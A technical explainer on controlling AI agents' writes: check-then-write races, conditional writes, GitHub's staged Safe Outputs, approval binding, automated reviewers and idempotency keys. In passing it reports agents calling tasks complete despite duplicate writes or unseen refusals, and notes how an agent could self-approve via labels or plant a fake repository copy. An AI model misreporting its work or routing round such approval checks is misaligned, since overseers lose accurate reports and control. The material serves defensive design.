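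These studies agree fairly well, but they all use the same airline tasks. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates from the policy and tested them on that policy's own tasks, and their replication changed only the random seeds. Zhang and colleagues adjusted two rules after comparing them with the benchmark's solutions. Gates for an unfamiliar policy would probably start with more mistakes. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second suitable benchmark and found none, since most either have tools that enforce their own rules or contain few tasks that give an agent reason to break them. They also didn't test whether a more forceful prompt would have produced part of the gain, or how much of the gain came from the explanation in the rejection message.

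### The state can change after the check

Even a correct gate with accurate data can let an illegal change through:

1. The gate reads ticket 4821 and finds it in review.
2. A reviewer notices a problem and sends the ticket back to open.
3. The gate, which has already decided to allow the call, forwards it.
4. The ticketing system sets the ticket to approved.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It is old, but agents lengthen the time between check and use, because a model may read a ticket, think for a minute and only then act. *CoAgent* (2026) explains that a value an agent has read stays in its context, and the agent treats it as current even after someone has changed it.

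*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of the problem in agents. It found that in 56 of 66 tasks needing at least two tool calls, the agent could act on something that had changed since it looked. Merging the lookup and the action into one tool cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. That makes a collision less likely, but someone can still change a ticket during that gap. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only two papers on the subject, including *Mind the Gap*.

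#### Making the write conditional

Databases solved this problem long ago by putting the condition into the write. Many systems give each record a version number that goes up with every change. A wrapper can record the version when the agent reads the ticket and send it along with the write:

```http
PATCH /tickets/4821
If-Match: "17"

{"status": "approved"}
```

If the reviewer's change has raised the version to 18, the ticketing system rejects the request, and the wrapper can then fetch version 18 and let the agent reconsider. The system compares the versions and writes the update in a single step, so no other change can happen in between.

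The version submitted with a write needs to come from the agent's own read, so that the check fails if the ticket has changed since then. Suppose the ticket stays in review, but its author rewrites the description after the agent has read it. If the gate took the version from its own lookup just before the write, the versions would match and the agent would approve text it had never seen. A version check can also miss this error when the agent writes nothing itself. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent sorted a ticket based on its first draft and passed its decision to other agents while the reporter was rewriting the ticket. The system compared versions only when an agent wrote something, so it didn't detect the error.

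A version check also stops writes for trivial reasons, because a new comment raises the number too. The alternative is to state the actual requirement:

```sql
UPDATE tickets SET status = 'approved'
WHERE id = 4821 AND status = 'in_review';
```

The database changes the ticket only if the ticket is still in review when the write command runs. If it isn't, the command changes no rows, and the wrapper reports a rejection. A wrapper built into the ticketing system can do this, but one outside it can do so only if the API accepts conditions on writes.

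Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared these methods on a real PostgreSQL database using 16 operations, such as publishing a data snapshot or granting a role. In the harshest test, a second program changed the data between the check and the write. Some of these changes made the write unsafe and others were harmless.

| Method | Unsafe writes, out of all attempts | Writes blocked after a harmless change |
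|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% |
| Check, then an ordinary write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Version recorded by the wrapper | 0% | 80% |
| Requirement inside the write | 0% | 0% |
| Transaction that locks the record | 0% | 0% |

A gate that checks the state and then forwards an ordinary call (second row) did no better than no check at all in a test designed to be the worst case. When the second program made its changes at random moments, the rate of unsafe writes was at most 0.2% with check-then-write, while it reached 66.0% without any check in one busy set-up. A plain gate therefore prevents most accidental conflicts, but it protects much less against someone who can choose when to change the state.

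The method in the fourth row covers only conditions that somebody thought to include, so it is weaker than it looks in the table. Zheng, Long and colleagues added five dangers that their conditions didn't mention, among them an approval that expired after the agent's read and a newer snapshot published in the meantime, and all five got through. The version check stopped the three that changed the record itself. It is cruder, but the shop may well prefer it for a rare and serious write, since a needless retry does little harm.

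The model should not supply the version number. In the same study, one small model gave a different version from the one it had been shown in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, and the unsafe write went through.

The content of the rejection message also matters. Small models tried the unsafe write again 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy. That fell to 1.6% when the message identified the failed requirement and gave the current value. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) takes the same approach with shared files, giving an agent whose write is rejected the file's current text, a list of changes, and a short reservation so that it can try again undisturbed.

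Common coding agents have only part of this protection. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three command-line agents. Claude Code's own file-writing tool rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent read it. Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overwrote the change, as did all three agents when writing through a shell command. In all 99 valid runs with real models, however, the other person's edit survived because the model reread the file or appended to it.

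#### When the deciding fact is in another record

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives an example of a conflict that a version number on each account would miss. A team has a limit of 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. Each request is checked against the same total of 9, so both are allowed, and the team ends the day having spent 11. Neither agent touched the other's account, so neither account's version changed unexpectedly.

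The remedy is a transaction, a group of database commands that take effect together or not at all, with a lock on the shared fact. If the shop kept its freezes and release requests in one database, a release could work like this:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT frozen FROM services
  WHERE name = 'checkout' FOR UPDATE;
-- if frozen is true: ROLLBACK and reject
INSERT INTO releases (service, version)
  VALUES ('checkout', '4.18.2');
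COMMIT;
```

`FOR UPDATE` locks the checkout service's row until the transaction ends. A manager who declares a freeze has to change that row, so the freeze takes effect either before the check or after the shop has recorded the release. In a test by Peng and Wu, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. Checking first and writing afterwards let about 80 through. Using Cedar to check the rule made no difference, because other transfers could still be written between the check and the write. With the check and the write in one protected step, exactly 50 went through.

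A lock works only if everyone who can change the fact respects it. In an experiment by Zheng, Long and colleagues, one program deleted a file record while another was adding a reference to it. When the delete command included a search for references, it still failed in all 100 overlapping trials because the new reference was not yet visible. When both programs first locked the same row, none of the 100 trials failed. An administrator who edits the freeze table through a tool that skips the lock would bring the problem back.

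The shop's real facts are in separate systems, with test results in the build system and freezes in a calendar. No single database transaction covers those two and the deployment system, and coordinating writes across several systems is a separate problem. When looking up these facts, the wrapper can at least leave the one most likely to change until last. It is better still if the deployment system itself checks for a freeze as the release starts.

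Waiting for a person's approval can stretch the gap from milliseconds to hours. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) demonstrates the risk with a file write that waited for approval while another session saved a newer version. After approval, the software rechecked who was asking, which file was involved and whether the permission still held. It didn't compare the file's revision, so it overwrote the newer text. This single staged run proves that the flaw exists but doesn't show how common it is. For cloud infrastructure, *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes comparing the live system with the state that the approval relied on, immediately before the approved action runs.

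## When should a write be held before it takes effect?

A gate allows or blocks a write while the agent waits, so it can use only the facts it can look up at that moment. It usually judges one write at a time. Staging holds a write for later review, so software can check a whole batch together and a person has time to read it, but the agent has often finished before the write is applied or rejected.

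### How GitHub stages an agent's writes

GitHub, which hosts source code and its associated tickets, has built a product around staged writes. GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents inside GitHub Actions, the company's service for automated jobs such as tests and deployments. GitHub (2026) opened it as a public preview on 11 June. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the designers assume an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and that one of their four principles is to "stage and vet all writes".

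Suppose the online shop runs its operations agent this way. The workflow belongs to the `shop/checkout` repository, and the payments team keeps its tickets, which GitHub calls issues, in `shop/payments`. A developer lists what the agent may request:

```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
safe-outputs:
  create-issue:
    target-repo: shop/payments
    max: 1
  add-comment:
    max: 1
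  dispatch-workflow:
    workflows: [release-staging]
    max: 1
```

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets out what happens when somebody opens an incident report:

1. GitHub Actions starts the agent in a container with a read-only token. A firewall limits its network connections.
2. The agent calls `create_issue`. The call goes to the Safe Outputs server, an MCP server in a separate container.
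3. The server compares the arguments with a schema. If they fit, it adds the request to a file and returns a success message. No ticket exists yet.
4. The agent exits. GitHub Actions stores the file and hands it to the next job.
5. That job has write permission and no contact with the agent. It filters the requests, enforces the limits, cleans the text and calls GitHub's API.

After two calls, the file might contain this, with one request on each line:

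```json
{"type": "create_issue", "temporary_id": "aw_pay01", "title": "Checkout errors since 09:40", "body": "Card payments fail at the last step."}
{"type": "add_comment", "body": "The payments team is tracking this in #aw_pay01."}
```

The agent can't know the ticket's number when it writes the comment, because the ticket doesn't exist yet. It uses a temporary identifier, `#aw_pay01`, which the write job replaces with the real number after creating the ticket.

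### What the write job checks

The agent can request only the operations the developer has listed, since the server offers no tools for other writes. The default limits are one new issue and one comment per run. A workflow with no list can still create one issue, unless its developer turns that off.

If the limit is three issues and the file contains four, the job rejects all four, because GitHub reasons that creating only some could leave an inconsistent state. The server also counts requests while the agent is running, so the agent can normally correct itself before the job rejects anything. But the limits apply to each run separately, so if twenty incident reports arrive in an hour, the agent can file twenty tickets.

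By default, the agent can write only to its own repository, but a developer can name another one or list several under `allowed-repos`. GitHub's specification requires exact names and forbids wildcards, while GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the reference page for developers, accepts `org/*` and even a lone `*`, which lets the agent name any repository. The specification also defines the `allowed-github-references` setting as a limit on where the agent may write, while the reference page defines it as a limit on which repositories' tickets the agent's text may link to. A team should test this setting before relying on it to restrict writes.

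Safe Outputs can also write to other companies' ticketing systems, but it restricts some writes more than others. For Linear, the developer fixes the team that receives new tickets. For Jira, the agent supplies the project, and the only controls on each operation are a maximum count and a preview switch. An agent limited to one Jira ticket could therefore file it in any project that the job's Jira account can reach, so the shop would have to restrict the account itself.

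The job then cleans the text by removing hidden HTML comments, replacing links to unlisted websites with "(redacted)", and disabling mentions of people with no connection to the project so that they don't get notifications.

When a request fails a check, the job rejects it, reports the error and processes the remaining requests. The agent can make one request depend on another, such as posting a comment only if an earlier update succeeded. A failure doesn't reverse requests that have already succeeded.

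### Preview is not approval

If `staged: true` is in its settings, the job skips every write and puts a preview in the run's summary, showing the full text and labels of each ticket it would have created. GitHub calls this "staged mode", a confusing name because the system stages every write anyway. GitHub's *Staged Mode* recommends running the workflow on a real event, reading the preview, adjusting the prompt or settings, and repeating until the output looks right. The developer then turns the preview off.

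Previewing writes is a good way to test a workflow, but it doesn't approve any particular write, because the agent runs again after the switch to live writes and may produce a different ticket from the one previewed.

### The threats that GitHub lists

The current specification is version 1.29.8, dated 1 October 2026. In the version of 19 May, GitHub described six threats. The October version has eight, and for each one GitHub states what risk remains after its defences:

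| Threat | A main defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Limits, allow-lists and text cleaning | Plausible but inappropriate content within the limits |
| Tampering with the settings | A hash (a digital fingerprint) of the settings, checked before the run | Someone who controls the repository can change the workflow |
| Leaked credentials | Masking of known secrets, scans for likely ones | New or disguised formats |
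| Exhausted resources | Limits on number, size and time | Heavy use within those limits |
| Writes to the wrong repository | Allow-lists | A mistake in the list |
| Poisoned memory shared between runs | Separate storage for each level of trust | A compromised machine can alter the storage |
| A fake copy of a repository (new) | A list of genuine copies, made before the run | The agent may redirect a permitted write to a folder it prepared |
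| Private data in public places (new) | A default block on public destinations | Developers can switch the block off outside strict mode |

The fake-copy threat reveals a weakness in the separation between the agent and the credentials. To turn the agent's code changes into a pull request, the system has to find the right copy of the repository in a workspace where the agent can create files. The agent could plant a folder there that is made to look like a different repository. According to GitHub, the server that searches for the copy holds a GitHub token, although the specification's diagram shows that server with no access to GitHub's API. The separation therefore seems more complete for tickets, which are only text, than for code.

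Over the same months, GitHub also moved the Safe Outputs server out of the agent's environment and into its own container. In September, GitHub specified that when an agent adds a label or updates an issue, the write job must take the issue's number from the event that started the run or from the settings. The job may use a number supplied by the agent only if the developer has allowed any target. GitHub added this routing check late, which shows how easily a design can check the destination of one operation and miss another's.

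GitHub rates many of its defences as highly effective, but those ratings are its own judgement. The first row of the table probably matters most in practice. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would count as plausible content within the limits. For such cases GitHub suggests monitoring, anomaly detection and periodic review, all of which can come too late to stop the write.

### What the agent loses

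An agent with direct access can create a ticket, read the response and decide what to do next, but a staged write returns only confirmation that the server has recorded the request. If GitHub's API then rejects the ticket because a label doesn't exist, the agent has already stopped running and can't choose another label.

GitHub reduces this problem by running some checks during the agent's call. The server checks a comment's length, mentions and links, and its errors include the limit and the actual number, so the agent can shorten the comment and try again. The server can also immediately report that a ticket duplicates another from the same run. Checks that need write permission or a response from the other system still have to wait.

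Deployments are harder. Suppose the shop wants its agent to release a fix to staging, watch the error rate for ten minutes, and release to production only if the errors stop. One staged run can't do this, because the release to staging starts after the agent exits. The shop needs a second run to read the results once the first release has finished. The agent also can't make a comment depend on the release's success, because GitHub doesn't allow operations that start other workflows to be prerequisites, as their effects happen outside the write job. The comment should therefore say only that the agent requested a release.

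The same gap can mislead the user. Zhang, Kweon and Han's agent often reported success when it learned of a refusal one turn late. If a request is refused after the agent exits, the agent never learns of the refusal. The write job should therefore send the final result directly to the user.

Holding a write also gives the record more time to change. Safe Outputs can require a ticket to have a certain label or title prefix before the agent may update it. The write job checks the ticket's current contents, so the update fails if a colleague has removed the label in the meantime. But a label check doesn't detect a rewritten description, so important updates still need to be checked against the version the agent read.

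### Which writes need a person

A person should approve a write when it could do serious harm that nobody can reverse, and when deciding whether it's right takes judgement that a rule can't capture. For a precise condition, such as whether the tests have passed, a gate is faster and more consistent. The shop might treat its agent's writes like this:

| Write | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on an internal incident | No hold | A colleague can correct it |
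| Ticket in the payments queue | Gate and daily limit | One bad ticket costs little, but a thousand would not |
| Release to staging | Gate | The tests and the version settle the question |
| Release to production | Gate, then approval | It reaches customers, and restoring the old version may not restore their data |
| Deletion of a storage volume | Approval, then a delay | A mistake may destroy the only copy |

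The last row adds a delay, like Railway's, because an approver can make a mistake too.

Whether to hold a write can depend on where it is made, even when the operation is the same. A comment on an internal ticket is easy to correct, but one on a public ticket could reveal a customer's details, and deleting it would not help if someone had already read it.

GitHub Agentic Workflows can hold writes for approval through an environment, a named set of secrets and protection rules. If the write credential is an environment secret and the rules require a reviewer, the job can't use the credential until a reviewer approves. This is a strong form of approval, but it covers the whole job. A reviewer can't accept the ticket and refuse the release, so the shop should put releases in a separate workflow. The environment setting also applies to a job called `pre_activation`, and the shop should make sure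 that reviewers don't have to approve a run before there is anything to read.

An agent must not be able to approve its own writes. GitHub lets a developer give an agent the operation for reviewing pull requests, and unless the developer restricts it, the agent can use it to approve a change. Another operation approves workflow runs that are waiting for permission. If a team uses a label to mark a release as approved, an agent with unrestricted labelling can add that label too.

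### What the approver must see

The approver needs the exact write and the facts that determine its effect. A request like the one in the PocketOS deletion would show only an opaque volume identifier. The mediation layer should look up the rest and present something like this:

```text
DELETE volume 3d2c42fb-...
  Used by:         checkout database, PRODUCTION
  Last write:      2 minutes ago
  Backups:         deleted together with the volume
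  Requested by:    ops-agent-3, for engineer-17
  Prompted by:     comment from an outside customer
  Agent's reason:  "Remove unused staging volume"
```

The first three facts come from the hosting provider, the identities from the signed token, and the comment from the layer's own log. Only the last line comes from the agent. If the approver saw that line alone, the deletion would look like routine cleanup. The agent might have written the line after a wrong guess or because an attacker's text prompted it, so the layer should label the line as the agent's account and put it after the facts.

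For an update, the approver should see the old and new values side by side. The display has to show long text in full, since an attacker can put the harmful part below where a preview stops.

### Binding the approval to the write

The shop's release gate rejected version 4.18.3 because the approval covered only 4.18.2. To apply the same test to any write, the layer ties each approval to one exact request:

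```json
{"approver":       "engineer-42",
 "request_sha256": "9f2c41...",
 "record_version": 17,
 "expires":        "2026-12-05T18:00:00Z",
 "uses_left":      1}
```

The `request_sha256` field is a hash of the request, so changing even one character of the request changes the hash. Just before the write, the layer hashes the request it is about to send and checks that the result matches this field. It then checks that the record is still at version 17, that the time limit has not passed and that the approval has not already been used. If any check fails, the layer requests a new approval.

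The hash has to cover everything that affects the result, including the destination, the operation and the account that will perform it. A hash of the title and description alone would let the agent move an approved ticket to a public project. The request must also use identifiers that always refer to the same thing. If it asks to deploy `latest`, the hash can still match after `latest` has come to refer to a different version of the software.

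If text is cleaned after approval, the published version can differ from what reviewers approved. In Safe Outputs, an environment's reviewers approve the write job before it starts, and the job then cleans the text. Reviewers can read the stored request, but the published text may lack a link they saw. Removing a suspicious link is usually harmless, but if approval must cover the exact text, the layer should clean the text first, then hash it and show it to reviewers.

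An approval has to expire because it can depend on facts that aren't in the record and may change. An engineer may approve a release at two o'clock knowing that the database team is available, but by midnight it may not be. The version check is still needed, since the record can change a minute after approval. The right time limit depends on the write. An hour may suit a production release, while approval for a planned deletion could reasonably last until the next working day.

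GitHub saves an agent's exact write requests in a file. If the write job fails, a maintainer or administrator can replay the requests from that file without running the agent again. They can do this even for requests that threat detection blocked, so a person can overrule the detector. GitHub's instructions give no time limit for replaying, so anyone who replays an old file should first check that its requests still make sense.

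### Approval by habit

Asking a person to approve every write can make the approvals worthless, because few people would keep reading carefully when almost every request is harmless. Suppose the shop's agents send 200 requests a day and one in 500 is harmful. At 30 seconds each, the reviewer spends 100 minutes a day reading requests and sees a harmful one about every two and a half days. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 99.8% of the time and finish much faster.

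The approval rate is a poor measure of careless reviewing, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of these requests and a careless one 100%. A better test is to plant requests that reviewers should refuse, with the execution step disabled, and count how many they refuse. The time spent on each request is also informative, since four seconds is too short to read a 300-line change.

The main remedy is to send reviewers fewer requests. If gates and limits settle 180 of the 200 daily requests and leave only the ones that could do harm, the reviewer has 20 left, which take ten minutes. About one in 50 of these should be refused, which gives the reviewer a reason to stay alert. Grouping similar requests also saves time, but a reviewer who approves 40 ticket closures with one click can miss one that doesn't belong in the group.

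Manual approval is much easier to justify for production releases than for comments, because delaying a release by ten minutes may do far less harm than shipping a bad one. GitHub treats manual approval gates in general as bottlenecks that defeat the purpose of automation, which is a fair objection to approving every comment.

### Automated reviewers

A second model can read every request without getting bored. GitHub's workflows can include a detection job between the agent and the write job, which uses a model with its own prompt to look for threats. In what GitHub calls warn mode, the response to a detected threat depends on the operation:

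| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Publish it with a visible warning | A new issue, a comment, a new pull request |
| Turn it into something easier to review | A change to an existing pull request becomes a new pull request |
| Stop it | Merging, closing an issue, adding a label, starting another workflow |

This division makes sense for writes that cause harm only once someone acts on them. For example, a reviewer sees the warning on a suspicious pull request before merging it. The division works less well for comments, because a comment that leaks a password has already exposed it by the time anyone reads the warning.

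Warn mode also lets a new issue or comment through, with a note about the error, if the detector crashes or returns an answer the software can't read. A team that handles confidential data would do better to block all writes in that case.

An automated reviewer may read text that an attacker has influenced, so whatever misled the agent can also mislead the reviewer, especially if both use the same model. The reviewer can also be too strict. In Im's test, the stronger judge marked most of the correct conversations as failures.

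These weaknesses matter less if the model can only add a hold and never remove one. The gates run first, the model flags unusual requests among those that passed, and a person decides on the flagged ones. A false alarm takes some of that person's time, and a missed threat leaves the shop no worse off than without the model. If the model can approve production releases by itself, a single successful injection may get one through.

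### Pull requests and infrastructure plans

Software teams staged changes for review long before they had agents. A pull request shows each changed line, runs the tests and leaves the main version of the code unchanged until someone merges it. An agent that writes code can therefore submit its work for review much as a human colleague does. GitHub's announcement of the technical preview of Agentic Workflows described a developer arriving in the morning to find new pull requests waiting for review.

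GitHub now offers an experimental operation that can merge a pull request once automatic policy checks pass, without waiting for human approval. GitHub also warns that a successful request for a review doesn't prove that the repository's rules require human approval. A team that wants a person to approve every merge therefore needs a repository rule that blocks merging without an approving review. It should also turn on GitHub's option to cancel approvals when new code arrives, because otherwise an agent that can push to the branch could change the code after a colleague has approved it.

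According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the two operations that write code protect certain files by default, and a developer can have the system open an issue for review when an agent tries to change them. This is useful for a file that defines the deployment process, because changing one line could remove the approval step from every later release.

Infrastructure tools go a step further and calculate a change's effects in advance. With Terraform, a common tool for managing cloud systems, an engineer can save a plan, inspect it and then apply that same plan:

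```shell
terraform plan -out=release.tfplan
terraform show release.tfplan
terraform apply release.tfplan
```

A Terraform plan lists what Terraform will create, change or destroy, so a reviewer can see that a seemingly minor edit would replace a database. Terraform won't apply a saved plan if its record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made, which gives the approval a built-in version check. But that record doesn't include changes someone has just made by hand in the cloud provider's dashboard, so a plan can be out of date and still pass this check.

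Most ticketing systems have no built-in way to preview a write. A wrapper can produce a simple preview of one update by reading the ticket and listing the fields that would change, but it can't easily predict what the ticketing system's own automation will do afterwards, such as emailing every customer who reported the problem when the ticket closes.

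## What happens when a write is repeated, interrupted or needs undoing?

A write can pass every check and still cause trouble because the agent never learns whether it took effect. Suppose the operations agent files its ticket about the failing payments:

1. The agent calls `create_ticket`, and the mediation layer forwards the call.
2. The ticketing system creates ticket 4830.
3. The connection drops before the reply gets back.
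4. The harness reports a timeout to the model.
5. The model calls `create_ticket` again, and the ticketing system creates ticket 4831.

Two engineers may now investigate the same fault. If the write had been a payment, the customer would have paid twice. Giving up after step 4 isn't safe either, because the timeout would look the same if the request had never arrived, and the payments team would then have no ticket.

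### Giving each write a key

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a write so that a repeat of the same request takes effect only once:

```http
POST /tickets
Idempotency-Key: ticket-incident-771

{"project": "PAYMENTS", "title": "Checkout errors since 09:40"}
```

The ticketing system stores the key with the result. When the second request arrives with the same key, the system returns ticket 4830 again instead of creating another. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes building this into every tool that writes, with keys and results kept for 24 hours by default. The first request must already carry the key, because if the agent adds one only when it retries, the ticketing system has nothing to match it with.

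The obvious way to make a key is to compute it from the request. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, use this formula, where the last item is the time rounded to a fixed interval:

```text
k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)
```

An idempotency key made by hashing the request and the time interval suits an ordinary program, which resends exactly the same request. A language model writes the request again and might change the title from "Checkout errors since 09:40" to "Payments failing at checkout since 09:40", which produces a different hash and a second ticket. Even an identical retry gets a new key if it falls in the next interval. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in frameworks that restore a failed agent from a saved checkpoint. The restored agent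 writes a slightly different request, the server treats it as new, and a customer may pay twice.

The Agent-First design computes the key only from fields that the tool's developer selects, so the developer can leave out the title. Selecting too few fields causes the opposite error. If the key contained only the queue, every new ticket for `PAYMENTS` that day would return the first one. The developer has to decide what counts as the same write, and for the shop that could be one ticket per incident:

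```python
def file_payments_incident(run, title, priority):
    key = f"ticket-incident-{run.incident_id}"
    request = saved.get_or_store(key, {"project": "PAYMENTS",

"title": title,

"priority": priority})
    return tickets.create(request, idempotency_key=key)
```

The incident number comes from the event that started the run, so the agent can't change it. `get_or_store` saves the first request before anything is sent and returns that copy on every later call. A retry therefore sends the original text even if the agent has reworded it, which matters because some services compare the contents as well as the key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) points out that the guarantee from Stripe, a payments company, depends on matching parameters and on how long Stripe keeps the key. If an agent times out on Friday and resumes on Monday, the service may no longer have its key.

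The wrapper should manage the keys itself so that the model never has to choose one. Liu and colleagues gave models a timed-out request, its valid key, an explanation of the tool's rules and an invalid key. When they labelled the invalid key "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions, compared with 39 of 40 when they labelled it "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

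### Model, harness or contract

Better models might avoid duplicate writes by checking whether the first attempt succeeded before they retry. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, September 2026) tested how far duplicates depend on the model, the harness and the tool's contract. The contract covers whether the API accepts an idempotency key with a write, and whether and how soon the agent can look up the result.

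Li built six simulated services, among them ticketing, billing, email and deployment, and injected twelve kinds of fault. Nine recent models carried out jobs such as opening an incident or releasing a new version, with an instruction to do everything exactly once. Some of them also ran in three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. A ledger that the agents couldn't see recorded every write that took effect. Over 25,930 trials, the kind of fault made a large difference. These are the results for the six strongest models:

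| Fault | What the agent sees | Trials with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The write succeeds and the reply gets lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The write succeeds and the server reports an error | Error 500 | 8% |
| The request is slow and takes effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivers the request twice | Success | 74% |

When the reply to a write was lost, the strong models nearly always checked for the record before retrying, found it and moved on. Two weaker models created duplicates in 18% of these trials. Checking does not prevent a duplicate when the first request is slow, because the agent can look for the ticket, find nothing and file another before the first request arrives. If the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees no error and has no reason to check.

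Li proves that checking alone can't solve the slow-request case unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. An agent that always finishes the job within ten minutes when its first request is lost must resend the request within that time. If the first request instead takes effect after an hour, the agent sees exactly the same things during those ten minutes, so it resends then too and creates a duplicate.

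The statistical analysis divides the faults in the same way. It estimates how much each factor contributes to the differences in duplicates that the analysis can explain:

| Factor | A lookup reveals what happened | A lookup can't reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% |
| Contract | 30% | 81% |
| Type of fault | 18% | 10% |

In a separate experiment that used only strong models, the harness contributed 3% and 0%. The model and the contract mattered about equally in that experiment when a lookup could settle the question (39% and 42%). A company that upgrades from a weak model can therefore expect fewer duplicates after lost replies, but little improvement for slow or repeated requests.

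Li then let every write accept a key and changed nothing else. Agents attached keys in 98% of trials, and the share of trials with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents retried a slow request with its original key 432 times, and none of those retries created a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these retries created duplicates. Agents changed the key only twice, once by adding `-retry1`. Both retries created duplicates, but two cases are little evidence of how often agents change their keys.

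Waiting before the lookup works if the delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a layer that waited 120 seconds before checking got 99% of trials right. Li also tried delays between 40 seconds and two hours:

| Method | Every write took effect exactly once | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides for itself | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
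| Wait 1 hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Every write accepts a key, and the layer attaches it | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

A mediation layer can also increase duplicates. Many client libraries automatically resend a failed request before reporting the failure to the model. In Li's trials, automatic resending cut the rate of fully correct outcomes from 72% to 50%, so a wrapper should disable it for any write without a key. Another layer gave the model a message that it would verify each write before a retry. One strong model, gpt-6-sol, then escalated to a person less often after slow requests, and its duplicate rate in those cases rose from 50% to 71%. The layer's lookup, like the model's, couldn't detect a request that was still in transit.

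The company can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate ticket, because the agent declared the task complete in 90% of the trials that produced one. The company would do better to search its ticketing system each night for incidents with two tickets.

Li's percentages describe what happens after a fault, and faults are much rarer in real systems. Li simulated the services and added the key and waiting experiments after registering the original plan. Without the instruction to act exactly once, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% in cases where a lookup could have prevented them.

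An idempotency key prevents a second ticket, but it doesn't finish an interrupted job. In *UndoBench* (Sah and colleagues, 2026), agents completed 83.5% of tasks when there were no faults and 39.0% when there were. Among the tasks they could do without faults, the recovery rate was 42.8% with plain retries and 53.5% with idempotency, a useful gain that still left nearly half of those tasks failing.

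### A crash between sending and hearing back

The mediation layer itself can stop at the wrong moment. If it sends the deployment request and crashes before it saves the reply, it may restart with no memory of having sent anything. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, a runtime for long-lived agents, deals with this by writing to durable storage in stages:

1. The runtime records what it is about to do.
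2. It sends the request.
3. It records the outcome.

After a crash, an entry that shows a request sent but no outcome gets the status "unknown". The runtime may query the provider for a receipt, if supported, but it never treats the request as failed or simply resends it. For a deployment, the shop's layer could check the list of recent releases and pass the case to an engineer if the list doesn't settle it. Resending would be safe if the request carried a key that the deployment system still has on record.

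Restoring the agent from a checkpoint raises a related problem, because it resets the agent's memory without undoing what the agent did in external systems. Zheng, Yang and colleagues warn that a restored agent can reuse a credential it has already used up. If the restore also reset the count of remaining uses on a single-use approval for a production release, the agent could use that approval again. The layer should therefore store the count somewhere a restore can't reach.

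### When only half the work is done

Many tasks need several writes in different systems. The operations agent might file a ticket, start a release of the corrected checkout service and email customers that payments work again. If the release then fails, the ticket describes a fix nobody received and the email is false. No database transaction covers the ticketing, deployment and email systems, so the three steps can't be rolled back together.

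The usual substitute is compensation, a later action that offsets an earlier one. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes sagas, a method that splits a long transaction into smaller ones and gives each a compensating operation that can undo its effects. Garcia-Molina and Salem published the method in 1987. When a step fails, the system runs the compensations for the finished steps, usually starting with the latest.

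Two earlier projects applied this idea to language-model agents. GoEX (2024) argued that the software running an agent should be able to undo its actions and confine the damage. SagaLLM (2025) prepares compensating actions when it builds a workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure, according to *POLAR* (2026). *RAC* objects that SagaLLM relies on prompting a language model for some of these steps, which the model can get wrong. A wrapper's developer can avoid that risk by writing and testing one compensating action for each operation, such as closing the ticket that `file_payments_incident` created.

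Compensation rarely reverses every effect of a write. Closing a ticket, for example, doesn't recover the hour an engineer spent reading it. Restoring the exact earlier state can even do more harm than leaving the mistake. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports this result from tests of ways to undo an agent's edit to a file. If a colleague had edited the file in the meantime, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work. Merging the old text with the new kept both when the edits were in different paragraphs and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. Similarly, deleting a database table that an agent had created returned the database to its exact earlier state but also deleted a row that someone else had added. A compensation therefore needs its own check that nobody has changed the record since the agent's write.

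### Holding the irreversible step until the end

Since some steps can't be offset, the safest plan is to delay them until the others have succeeded. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, released a system in February that does this by sorting writes into three main kinds:

| Kind of write | Shop example | When it takes effect | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable | A draft report in the agent's workspace | At the end | The system discards it |
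| Reversible | A ticket, or a release to staging | At once | The system closes the ticket or restores the old version |
| Irreversible | An email to customers | At the end | The system never sends it |

For Atomix, a developer writes a short adapter for each tool, about 17 lines on average. The adapter specifies the resource a call touches, the kind of write, an idempotency key and, if there is one, the compensation. Atomix groups related calls into a transaction and records everything the agent reads and writes during the transaction. The harness then seals the transaction so that no more calls can join.

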